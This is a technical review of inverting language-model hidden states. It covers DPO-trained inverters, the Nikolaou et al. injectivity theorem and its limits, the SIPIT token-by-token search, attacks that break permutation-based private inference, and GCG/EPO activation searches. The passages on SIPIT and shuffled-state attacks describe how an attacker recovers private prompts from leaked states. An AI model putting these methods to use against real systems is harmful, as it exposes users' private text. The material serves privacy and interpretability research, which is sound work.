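The inverter invented far fewer names than the verbalizers even before DPO, probably because it reconstructs the text before any question is asked. A verbalizer asked for a patient's name tends to produce one, whereas the inverter usually writes something like "a 45 year old woman", so the answering model has no name to report. Four rounds of DPO made the inverter less accurate on age and sex, with sex no more accurate than guessing, but raised its score for the patient's main complaint from 38 to 51, about level with the best verbalizer.

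DPO also didn't make names and numbers in the reconstructions more accurate overall. In the tests of different rewards, the F1 score for these details was 23.2 before DPO and 22.8 after one round with the full reward. Without the term $A$ it fell to 21.1, so that term mostly prevented a decline. After DPO, the inverter sometimes replaced a false detail with a vaguer description. One request asked about a herb that an unaccredited practitioner claimed could cure all illnesses. Before DPO, the inverter wrote about a supplement called NeuroBoost, which the request never mentioned. Afterwards it wrote about a new health product and whether to trust it.

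### What a low score can mean

A low reconstruction score has at least three possible explanations: the activation lacks the information, the inverter fails to extract it, or the test text is too unlike the training texts.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues' inverters could not recover most of the exact wording of long inputs from a single activation. They conclude that the activation loses this wording, but their results don't establish that. As with embeddings, the vector has ample room for the text, since 256 tokens take about 4,300 bits and each Llama-3.2-3B activation has 3,072 numbers. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the last state should also identify the prompt, although the states of similar prompts may differ too little for a practical decoder to tell them apart.

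Better training often raises an inverter's score on the same activations, which shows that the earlier inverter missed some of the information in them. In the Rep2Text experiments, BERTScore rose from 64 with 10,000 training texts to 80 with 640,000, and it was still rising slowly at the end. In the AVPO results, one round of DPO lowered the detail score on Wikipedia texts for the Llama-3.1-8B inverter at layer 31, although the activations had not changed. About 13% of the inverter's outputs had become repetitive, and these accounted for about 70% of the decline.

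Unfamiliar text can hurt one inverter much more than another. The vec2text base model and Rep2Text were both trained on Wikipedia and tested on Mistral-7B activations. On summaries of clinical notes, vec2text's ROUGE-L fell from 35 to 13, while Rep2Text's fell from 38 to 34. Most of vec2text's drop therefore can't be due to information missing from the activations.

Li and colleagues tested only on text unlike the training passages, so any of the three explanations could account for their BLEU of 13 for a single activation. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the low score by itself, because their inverter for all positions was trained on the same passages and scored 95 on the same texts. Testing the single-activation inverter on held-out MS MARCO passages would show how much the change of domain lowered its score.

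## Whether different prompts can give the same hidden state

If two prompts gave exactly the same hidden state, no inverter could tell from that state which prompt had produced it. In a paper published in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, different prompts give different last-position hidden states with probability 1. This holds even though parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then rescales the vector, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same output.

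Layer normalisation is defined on every possible vector, and it maps some different vectors to the same output. A language model receives only text, and there are finitely many texts up to any given length, so two different prompts need not produce vectors that collide. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction, finding that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary vectors but are invertible when the inputs are restricted to text.

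### The theorem

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the top-layer state at the last position of prompt $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. If developers choose the starting parameters at random and train for $T$ steps to reach $\theta_T$, then

$$\Pr\left[\text{there are prompts } s \neq s' \text{ with } r(s;\theta_T) = r(s';\theta_T)\right] = 0.$$

The probability is over the random starting parameters. The proof assumes that:

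- the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length;
- the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, its states have at least four entries, and every layer has at least one attention head;
- the MLPs use a real-analytic activation function (defined below), and layer normalisation adds a small positive constant before dividing, so that it never divides by zero;
- the starting parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or uniform one, which gives zero probability to any single setting;
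- training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, on single examples or batches.

Nikolaou and colleagues report that Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed a weaker result in 2025. If two prompts differ at some position, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives them different states at that position. For example, "Cancel the order now" and "Confirm the order now" would almost surely have different states at the first word, but their states at "now" could still be the same. The result also applied only before training.

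### How the proof works

The proof fixes two prompts and varies the model's parameters. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial that can have infinitely many terms. Matrix products (which are polynomials), the exponentials in attention, and common activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are all real-analytic. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero. So for a fixed prompt, the whole network is a real-analytic function of its parameters.

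For prompts $s$ and $s'$, define

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, $x^2 - y$ is zero along a curve, and a curve has no area. The activation function ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, isn't analytic and doesn't have this property, since it is zero for every negative $x$ but not for positive $x$.

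The remaining step is to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, which takes only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, the proof sets all the layers' weights to zero, so that the layers add nothing. The last state is then the last token's vector plus its position's vector, and the proof chooses these vectors so that the sums differ for the two prompts.

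"Cancel the order now" and "Confirm the order now" have the same length and the same last token, so their last hidden states can differ only if information about the first word reaches the last position. The construction sets up one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. At that place, it gives the first prompt's token a vector $\mathbf{e}$ and the second prompt's token a zero vector. The head copies this information to the last position, so only the first prompt's last state receives a substantial amount of $\mathbf{e}$. As written, the construction also gives $\mathbf{e}$ to the shared last token, so it fails if the second prompt has that token at the place of difference. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

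Each pair of prompts therefore gives the same hidden state only on a set of parameters with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and a random initialization almost surely falls outside it.

Training could in principle move the parameters into a collision set. A map that sends every point $(x,y)$ to $(x,0)$, for instance, squashes the whole plane onto a line. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent can't do this. With loss $\mathcal{L}$ and step size $\eta$, one step moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This map can flatten a region only where the determinant of its matrix of derivatives, $D\phi = I - \eta\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$, is zero. This determinant is also real-analytic, so again one setting where it isn't zero is enough. With all parameters at zero, it equals

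$$\det D\phi(0) = \left(1 - \eta^2\|w\|^2\right)^d,$$

where $d$ is the length of the state and $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution for the next token. The length of $w$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1.

Each step can thus stretch and bend the parameter space but not flatten it, except on a set of measure zero. So if the parameters had a density before the step, they have one after it, and the same holds for every later step.

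### Exceptions and models outside the theorem

Some parameter choices violate injectivity. If two vocabulary entries have the same vector, prompts that differ only in which of the two they use give the same states. Making two position vectors equal and removing all other position information has a similar effect. Setting all parameters to zero gives every prompt the same state. The theorem allows for these cases because random initialisation and training reach them with probability zero.

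It's less clear how well the assumptions fit the models people use. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the activation functions of 18 models were all real-analytic, and concluded that the models fall within the scope of their analysis. But the analysis has other requirements. One of the 18, Mixtral-8x7B, sends each token to two of eight sub-networks in every layer, and a hard choice like this isn't analytic. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with Adam, a variant that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients.

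The assumption about position vectors is a more serious problem, because Llama and Mistral models have none. They encode position by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights, but not the vectors that attention averages. Suppose such a model receives the prompts "no" and "no no" with nothing in front, and "no" is one token each time. Every position starts with the same vector, so attention averages identical vectors and gives the same result whatever the weights are. The positions therefore remain identical after every layer. The two prompts have the same last state for every parameter setting, so the theorem as stated is false for this design.

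These models normally place a special start token before every prompt. This adds a different token to attention's average and generally makes the hidden states differ, so the example isn't a practical way to cause collisions. But it shows that the proof needs position vectors, which it uses to separate prompts that end in the same token but have different lengths.

The proof doesn't apply to models with ReLU or with quantised (coarsely rounded) weights, because they fail its assumptions, but that doesn't mean they have collisions. A post on the Lozeve blog, which otherwise explains the proof clearly, claims that such models will not be injective, but that doesn't follow.

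### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the Euclidean distance between the states was below $10^{-6}$, and found none in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distances, and the last two models in it had weights rounded to 4 bits.

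| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances between states grow with depth, but that doesn't necessarily make later states easier to tell apart. In many models the norms of the states also grow, which increases the distances.

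The pairs of prompts with the closest hidden states were nearly identical texts. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they were typically snippets of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end. The researchers saw no pair of clearly different prompts with comparably close states.

In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the resulting states. The smallest distances were again far above the threshold. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt. But GPT-2 small, the other model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives only about 12.6 billion pairs across all ten prompts.

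These totals also imply that the test compared just continuations of the same prompt, which differ only in their last token. Such a difference shows up most easily in the last hidden state, because the last token's vector enters directly at that position, while an earlier difference has to reach it through attention.

In another experiment, they tested this harder case by adding the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The smallest last-layer distances were 3.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini. The different openings therefore still affected the last state after a shared ending of about a dozen tokens, but the test doesn't show whether they would after one of hundreds of tokens.

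Rounding the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. Nikolaou and colleagues say rounding more than doubled the smallest distances, but their figures only partly support this. With 4-bit weights, the smallest last-layer distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.136 to 1.748 for Mistral-7B. The full-precision figures in this comparison also differ from those in the table above, which gives 0.620 for Llama, so the distances are best treated as rough.

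The Lozeve blog calls the collision tests a sanity check, since no test can cover all prompts and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. That seems right. The search would have exposed a model that often gave different texts the same hidden state, but it can't confirm a claim about every prompt, because 100,000 prompts are a negligible share of the possible ones.

### Computers store finitely many values

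The theorem treats parameters and states as real numbers with unlimited precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. This affects the theorem in two ways.

A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has measure zero. A theorem that allows exceptions on a set of measure zero therefore doesn't strictly rule out collisions in any stored model. It still makes them implausible in a particular case, because rounded random numbers usually behave much like unrounded ones.

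Rounding the states has a stronger consequence, which follows from simple counting rather than from anything in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper. A state with $d$ entries of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bd}$ values, while there are $|\mathbb{V}|^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens. Once there are more prompts than states, at least two prompts must share a state. This happens when

$$n > \frac{b\,d}{\log_2|\mathbb{V}|}.$$

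A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so if they are stored as 32-bit numbers, there are at most $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states. Each token takes about 17 bits to specify.

| Model | Entries per state | Collisions certain beyond, at 32 bits | Collisions certain beyond, at 16 bits | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1,573 tokens | 786 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
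| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 7,724 tokens | 3,862 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |

Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts far longer than either bound, so some of its prompts must share exactly the same last state. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so at 32 bits there are enough possible states for every prompt to have its own, though this doesn't prove that every prompt does.

The argument shows that colliding prompts exist but gives no way to find them, and most sequences of 7,700 random tokens are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable, so each token carries less information. If it carries 3 to 4 bits per token, a rough figure based on how well language models predict it, collisions between ordinary texts are guaranteed only beyond about 33,000 to 44,000 tokens. They may begin earlier, since a model probably never produces most of the values its states could take.

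Finite precision gives little reason to expect collisions in the last state for prompts of a few hundred tokens. But it does prevent the last state from identifying the exact text of a prompt as long as a book, whatever the theorem implies for real numbers. The states at all positions together don't have this limit, because their number grows with the prompt.

### Different states can still be unreadable

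The theorem guarantees that the distance between two states is greater than zero, but it gives no minimum, so the difference can be too small to use in practice. For example, a code could give each word in a small vocabulary a number from 100 to 999 and write a text as one decimal, with three digits per word. Different texts always give different numbers, so one real number can hold a text of any length. But a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits, so a computer that stored the code this way could recover only the first two words. Information in a hidden state could likewise be present in exact arithmetic but lost to rounding or added noise.

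Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the reason isn't missing information. That holds for exact states that satisfy the theorem. It is less useful to someone with a rounded or noisy copy, who may be unable to detect differences smaller than the noise. The measured distances between states are reassuring because they are far larger than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, but they cover only the prompts that the researchers tried.

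Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given last state, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that prompt, even when the state is exact. There are far too many prompts to try them all. The search algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues derive from their theorem avoids this problem by using the states at all positions.

Injectivity is also no evidence about what a model has learned, because the theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Finding that a trained model gives different prompts different states therefore doesn't show whether it represents a prompt's subject or a speaker's intentions.

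Different hidden states don't prove that the model uses the differences. In the experiment with the shared ending, the 10,000 openings produced 10,000 different last hidden states, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the most likely next token was "dog" regardless of the opening.

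## Exact prompt recovery, one token at a time

An attacker who has a layer's hidden states at every position can recover the prompt exactly, without training an inverter. The state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so an attacker who knows the first $t-1$ can run the model with each vocabulary token at position $t$ and keep the one that reproduces the observed state. Nikolaou and colleagues call their version of this search SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates).

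### Testing the candidates

Let $\pi$ be the prefix recovered so far and $F(v;\pi,t)$ the state that the model computes at position $t$ when token $v$ follows $\pi$. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the search with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". The table adds invented states with two entries each.

| Position | Known prefix | Observed state | State if token is a | State if token is b | State if token is c |
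|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.4) |
| 2 | a | (0.1, 1.4) | (1.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 1.4) | (−0.3, 0.9) |

Only `a` matches at position 1. The attacker then puts `a` in front of each candidate for position 2, where only `b` matches. Recovering this two-token prompt takes at most six tests, while there are nine possible two-token prompts. A ten-token prompt would take at most 30 tests, while there are 59,049 possible prompts.

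The full algorithm works as follows for $T$ observed states $\hat{h}_1, \dots, \hat{h}_T$ from layer $\ell$:

1. Start with an empty prefix $\pi$ at position $t = 1$.
2. Choose a token $v$ that the search has not yet tried at this position, and run the first $\ell$ layers on $\pi$ followed by $v$.
3. If $\|F(v;\pi,t) - \hat{h}_t\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, append $v$ to the prefix and move to the next position. Otherwise, return to step 2.
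4. Stop when all $T$ positions have a token.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, the search needs at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ tests, compared with $|\mathcal{V}|^T$ for trying every prompt of that length. It succeeds if no two tokens give the same state after the same prefix.

This condition is weaker than the injectivity theorem, because it compares only prompts that have the same length and differ in their last token. The proof doesn't need position vectors for such prompts, so the guarantee should extend to Llama and Mistral models, although the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. Some very long prompts must share a last state, but that isn't a problem here because the number of candidates at each position doesn't grow with the prompt.

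### Choosing which tokens to try first

In random order, the search tries about half the vocabulary at each position before it finds the right token. SIPIT shortens this with gradients. It places a continuous vector $e$, called the proxy, where the unknown token's vector would go, and computes

$$g = \nabla_e\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(e;\pi,t) - \hat{h}_t\|^2.$$

It moves $e$ a small step against $g$, ranks the vocabulary by how close each token's vector is to $e$, and tests the nearest untried token. If that token fails, it repeats the process. After every 50 candidates, it resets $e$ to the nearest untried token's vector.

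The proxy rarely matches any real token's vector, but it only determines the order in which candidates are tried. The search accepts a candidate only after checking it by running the model on that token, so a bad proxy slows the search but doesn't cause errors.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 of them random tokens. They compared it with the same search in random order and with HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method they adapted from work on image-text models.

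| Method | Prompts recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

SIPIT was about 140 times faster than random order, although its times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds. The random search also recovered every prompt, so exact recovery comes from testing the candidates, and the gradient only makes the search fast enough to be practical. HardPrompts is a weak comparison because it is meant to find prompts that work well, not to recover a particular one.

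A second experiment tested SIPIT on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts of 10 tokens for each model. SIPIT recovered every prompt, trying on average 0.19% of Mistral's vocabulary and 0.21% of Llama's. If these are averages per position, we can compare the number of candidates tried for one prompt with the worst case.

| For one 10-token prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
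|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,255 |
| Worst case ($T\lvert\mathcal{V}\rvert$) | 320,000 | 1,282,550 |
| Expected in random order | About 160,000 | About 641,000 |
| Tried by SIPIT | About 610 | About 2,700 |
| Mean time | 112 seconds | 549 seconds |

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for recovery grows in proportion to vocabulary size. Two models are weak evidence for that, but recovery would remain practical for larger vocabularies even if the relationship is only approximate.

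SIPIT also works on unfamiliar text, which often defeats trained inverters. On GPT-2, it recovered every prompt in a test with 50 prompts of 100 tokens from each source. Recovery took an average of 146 seconds for web text like GPT-2's training data, 129 seconds for Wikipedia and 107 seconds for random tokens. A random password in a prompt would therefore be no safer than ordinary prose. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that random tokens are faster to recover because they produce more widely separated states, which give clearer gradients.

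### Ranking candidates with a language model

A few months before SIPIT, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) described the same token-by-token search with a different way of ordering the candidates. The search used a language model, in this case the attacked model itself, to predict which tokens were likely to follow the recovered prefix, and tested those first. It tried about 100 candidates per position on average, and a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes.

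They tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 web texts cut to at most 50 tokens and hidden states from six layers between layers 1 and 26. It recovered every text from Gemma at all six layers. From Llama, it recovered every text at the first four layers tested, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The texts were newer than both models' training data, so the models can't have memorised them.

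As published, this attack accepts the first candidate within the tolerance. It goes through the whole vocabulary only if none passes, and then picks the closest. Nikolaou and colleagues wrongly describe it as having to score the whole vocabulary before committing to a token. SIPIT's main advance over it is the proof that the right token will be the only match. Ordering candidates with a language model should be quick on predictable prose and slow on random strings, whereas SIPIT's gradient ordering doesn't depend on how likely the text is.

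A language model's prior usually affects only the speed of this search, whereas a trained inverter's prior can put an invented name in the output. The search can still return a wrong token if the tolerance is too loose. In the rare failures that Thomas and colleagues examined, the language model ranked a wrong token ahead of the right one, and the wrong token's state was close enough to pass. This happened mainly around unexpected line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words. The correct token typically had a smaller error, so testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would have avoided the mistake.

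### How much error the search tolerates

The tolerance can't be zero, because an attacker who runs the right prompt on different hardware may get slightly different states. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order.

Suppose the observed state is $\hat{h}_t = F(s_t;\pi,t) + \delta_t$, where $s_t$ is the true token and $\delta_t$ is the error. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates at that position:

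$$\Delta = \min_{v \ne v'} \|F(v;\pi,t) - F(v';\pi,t)\|.$$

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT recovers the prompt if the error $\delta_t$ at every position satisfies $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon < \Delta/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance the attacker sets. The true token passes because its state is within $\varepsilon$ of the observation. Any other token's state is at least $\Delta$ from the true one, so it is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ from the observation, which is more than $\varepsilon$. In the three-token example, $\Delta$ is 0.85 at position 1 and 0.64 at position 2, so errors shorter than 0.32 don't prevent recovery. Errors don't build up along the prompt, because the attacker computes each set of candidate states afresh from the recovered tokens.

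Attackers can't compute $\Delta$ without running every candidate. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no candidate passes, or choosing it in advance from other texts. Thomas and colleagues chose theirs in advance, using 50 texts.

A measurement on GPT-2 small gives an idea of the size of $\Delta$. Nikolaou and colleagues appended each of 1,000 tokens to each of 100 prompts and computed the resulting states. The distance between the closest two states, averaged over the prompts, was 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last. Errors smaller than half these distances, about 0.9 and 2.3, would then be safe for an average prompt. The true limits are lower, since the full vocabulary has 50 times as many tokens and some prompts have smaller gaps than the average. They are probably still far larger than ordinary rounding differences.

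The condition covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at another candidate's state, but random noise rarely does. If the attacker tests the whole vocabulary and takes the closest state, a wrong token is chosen only if the error's component towards that token's state exceeds half the distance between that state and the correct one. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length $r$ has a typical component of only about $r/28$ in any given direction. Even with many wrong tokens to rule out, this search should find the right one under random noise several times longer than $\Delta/2$, though it requires testing every token.

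Nikolaou and colleagues present the experiment with 4-bit weights as a test of robustness to noise. It tests this only if the candidate states came from different weights than the observed states, because an attacker running the same rounded model would reproduce the observed states almost perfectly. The paper doesn't make clear which weights they used for the candidates.

### Committing to a token only once

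SIPIT tests a real token after every gradient step. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a study from July 2026, examines a method that tests tokens only after the continuous search ends. At each position, the method optimises a proxy for up to $K$ steps, then tests the $C$ tokens whose vectors are nearest to the proxy, in order of distance. It accepts the first token that reproduces the state. If none does, it uses the nearest token, even though that token failed the test.

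The experiments used only GPT-2 small, top-layer states and prompts of 10 tokens.

| Source of prompts | Steps $K$ | Candidates $C$ | Prompts | Exact match | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 seconds |
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 seconds |
| Web text | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 seconds |
| Web text | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 seconds |

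The study attributes the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. Raising $K$ from 250 to 2,000 while holding $C$ at 2,000 increased exact match from about 14% to 84%, so both changes probably helped. The researchers also ran the released SIPIT code on the same 100 web prompts as their own method. SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while their method's best setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

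Most failures came from the fallback. In the 450-prompt test, the most common wrongly recovered tokens were "the", the comma, " and" and " of", and 417 of the 542 errors were on tokens that begin with a space. The study's explanation is that common words' vectors are crowded together, so a slightly inaccurate proxy ends up nearest to the wrong one. It concludes that names, technical terms and numbers are easier to recover, which would make the sensitive parts of a text the most exposed.

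These counts don't establish that common words and tokens beginning with a space are harder to recover. Common words would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard, and GPT-2's tokenizer includes a leading space in most words in running text. About 150 prompts failed, averaging between three and four errors each. Some of those errors probably followed from an earlier one, because a wrong token in the prefix changes every later candidate state. The failure rate for each kind of token, measured at the first error in each prompt, would be better evidence.

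An attacker can also tell, without seeing the original prompt, whether the method has recovered it correctly. After choosing each token, the method runs the model on that token and compares the result with the observed state. The accumulated mismatch stayed around $10^{-11}$ for prompts it recovered completely, while for the others it was roughly ten billion times larger by the end of the prompt. SIPIT gives the same assurance because it accepts only tokens that reproduce the state. When the July 2026 method detects a failed position, it could test the remaining tokens there, which would remove most of its errors.

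### What the attacker needs

All three searches require the hidden states at every position of one layer, for example from a leaked cache, and the model's weights up to that layer. The attacker must also know which layer the states came from, but could probably find out by trying each layer on the first few tokens.

Exact recovery can also work when the hidden states are shuffled. Some proposed services let an outside company run a model on a private prompt while seeing only shuffled hidden states, because there are supposedly too many orderings to try. Thomas and colleagues broke three such schemes. If the service shuffles the positions, the attacker compares each single-token prompt with all the observed states, because exactly one of them depends on the first token alone. The attacker removes the match and continues with two-token prompts. If the service shuffles the entries within each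 vector, the attacker sorts the entries of both vectors before comparing them, since sorting gives the same result whatever the original order. When both kinds of shuffling were used together, the attack still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of texts exactly.

An attacker with only the last position's state can't search this way. That state depends on every token, so the attacker can't check a guess for the first token before guessing the rest. By the injectivity theorem, the state identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. Zhao and colleagues soon tried trained inverters on the single-state problem, but these recover only part of the wording.

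An attacker with the model's weights could at least check such a reconstruction by running the model on it and comparing the last states. If the prompt was short and the states matched to within rounding error, the reconstruction would almost certainly be the original.

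## Finding any text that reproduces a given activation

SIPIT looks for the one prompt that produced the observed states. Interpretability researchers often want to find all the texts that a model represents in nearly the same way, because what those texts share is probably what the activation encodes. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) gives the example of "John is a doctor". If "Mary is a doctor" produces a similar activation and "John hates apples" doesn't, the activation probably encodes the profession and not the name.

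Different texts can produce nearly the same activation without contradicting the injectivity theorem, which guarantees only that different prompts don't produce exactly the same state. Whether a text counts as a near match depends on the distance measure and the threshold we choose.

### Searching over tokens

One family of methods starts with an arbitrary string and improves it by swapping tokens. Let $L$ be the mismatch between the string's activation and the target. If $e_i$ is the vector of the token at position $i$, replacing it with another token's vector $e'$ changes the mismatch by approximately

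$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One backward pass estimates the effect of every possible token swap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used this estimate, with a beam search, to find short phrases that make a model give a chosen wrong answer on any input. The estimate is rough because the new token's vector is rarely close to the old one. GCG, a later method for making chat models misbehave, uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on several hundred of them and keeps the best.

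The other family optimises a continuous vector at each position and converts the vectors to tokens afterwards, which loses much of the match to the target activation. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) limits this with a penalty that keeps each vector close to a real token. It then tests tokens one position at a time, as SIPIT does. The recovered text still contained some strange tokens and syntax errors, even though the attack had the activations at every position.

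EPO, the search by Thompson and colleagues, extends GCG by also rewarding fluency. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues ran both methods on 64 activations from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, using strings of 32 tokens (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, 2026). GCG's strings were as improbable as random tokens. EPO's were much more probable but still mostly broken. For a sentence ending in "the productive future R&D", EPO's best string included "Ottawas future research agenda. Second, it".

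The strings weren't close matches either. Both methods averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.39 with the target, where the original text would score 1. The best passages in a 10-million-token web sample averaged 0.56. These figures somewhat understate how well search can do, because the methods optimised the raw cosine, while the researchers scored them after subtracting the model's average activation. GCG led EPO by 0.034 on the raw cosine but had no lead on the adjusted one, so the ranking of methods also depends on the distance measure.

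If an unreadable string does match closely, the activation doesn't clearly distinguish it from the original. Interpreting such a string by its recognisable words and treating the rest as noise is risky. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested garbled prompts that reproduce a natural prompt's effect on a model's output. Replacing a single token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the output more for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones, so the apparent noise contributed to the effect. *RLPrompt* (2022) found that gibberish prompts optimised for one model also worked well on others, so they are not merely quirks of a single network. Both results concern outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

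### Sampling the neighbourhood of an activation

A single input that reproduces an activation doesn't show which of its properties the other matching inputs share. To find them, *InversionView* (2024) trained a decoder to generate many inputs with similar activations. One test used a small model that counts how often a target character occurs in a string. At one layer, inputs with similar activations had the same count but different target characters, so the activation encoded the count without the character. For instance, "ccmzc" with target "c" and "mmcmz" with target "m" would have similar activations because both counts are 3.

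Luo and colleagues extended this approach to larger models and gave it a numerical test. For a target activation $\hat z$, they weight each text $x$ by how close its activation $z(x)$ is. With the prior written out, the distribution is

$$P(x; \hat z) \propto p(x)\, k\!\left(\frac{d(z(x), \hat z)}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $d$ is a distance (they use cosine distance, one minus cosine similarity), $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, and $k$ is a function that falls with distance, such as $e^{-d^2}$ or a hard cut-off. Their formula omits the prior $p(x)$, but they apply one implicitly by considering only prompts of the kind that a given task uses. If $\epsilon$ is very large, every text fits and the distribution is just the prior. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, only exact pre-images remain, which for an injective map means only the original text.

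Random texts almost never land near a given activation, so Luo and colleagues train a generator. They first fine-tune GPT-2 small on the task's prompts and freeze it. They then add control layers, which add to the state $h_i$ at each position a vector computed from the activation. Without bias terms, it is

$$\tanh(\langle Q h_i, K \hat z\rangle)\, V \hat z,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The activation can therefore influence some words more than others.

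A generator trained on texts paired with their exact activations would learn to return the original text. Luo and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to each activation, with a density proportional to $k$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy activation $\hat z$ came from text $x$ is then proportional to $p(x)$ times the noise density at $\hat z - z(x)$. This is the distribution above, so a generator trained to predict the text from the noisy activation learns to sample from it.

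To test whether an activation encodes a property $f$, such as the profession in a sentence, they measure how often sampled texts share that property with the original $\hat x$:

$$\text{FCR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, \hat z)}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\hat z)}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x) = f(\hat x)].$$

This feature consistency rate needs a baseline, because texts drawn from the prior alone would sometimes agree. With six equally common translation tasks, for example, they'd agree on the task about a sixth of the time.

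### What the samples showed

The first test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". Luo and colleagues examined the outputs of all 144 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) at the last position. The table gives some of the samples for that sentence.

| Head | Distance | Sampled text | Shared with the original |
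|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 9 | 0.007 | After Mary and Jeffrey went to the garden, Mary gave a drink to | Mary gives |
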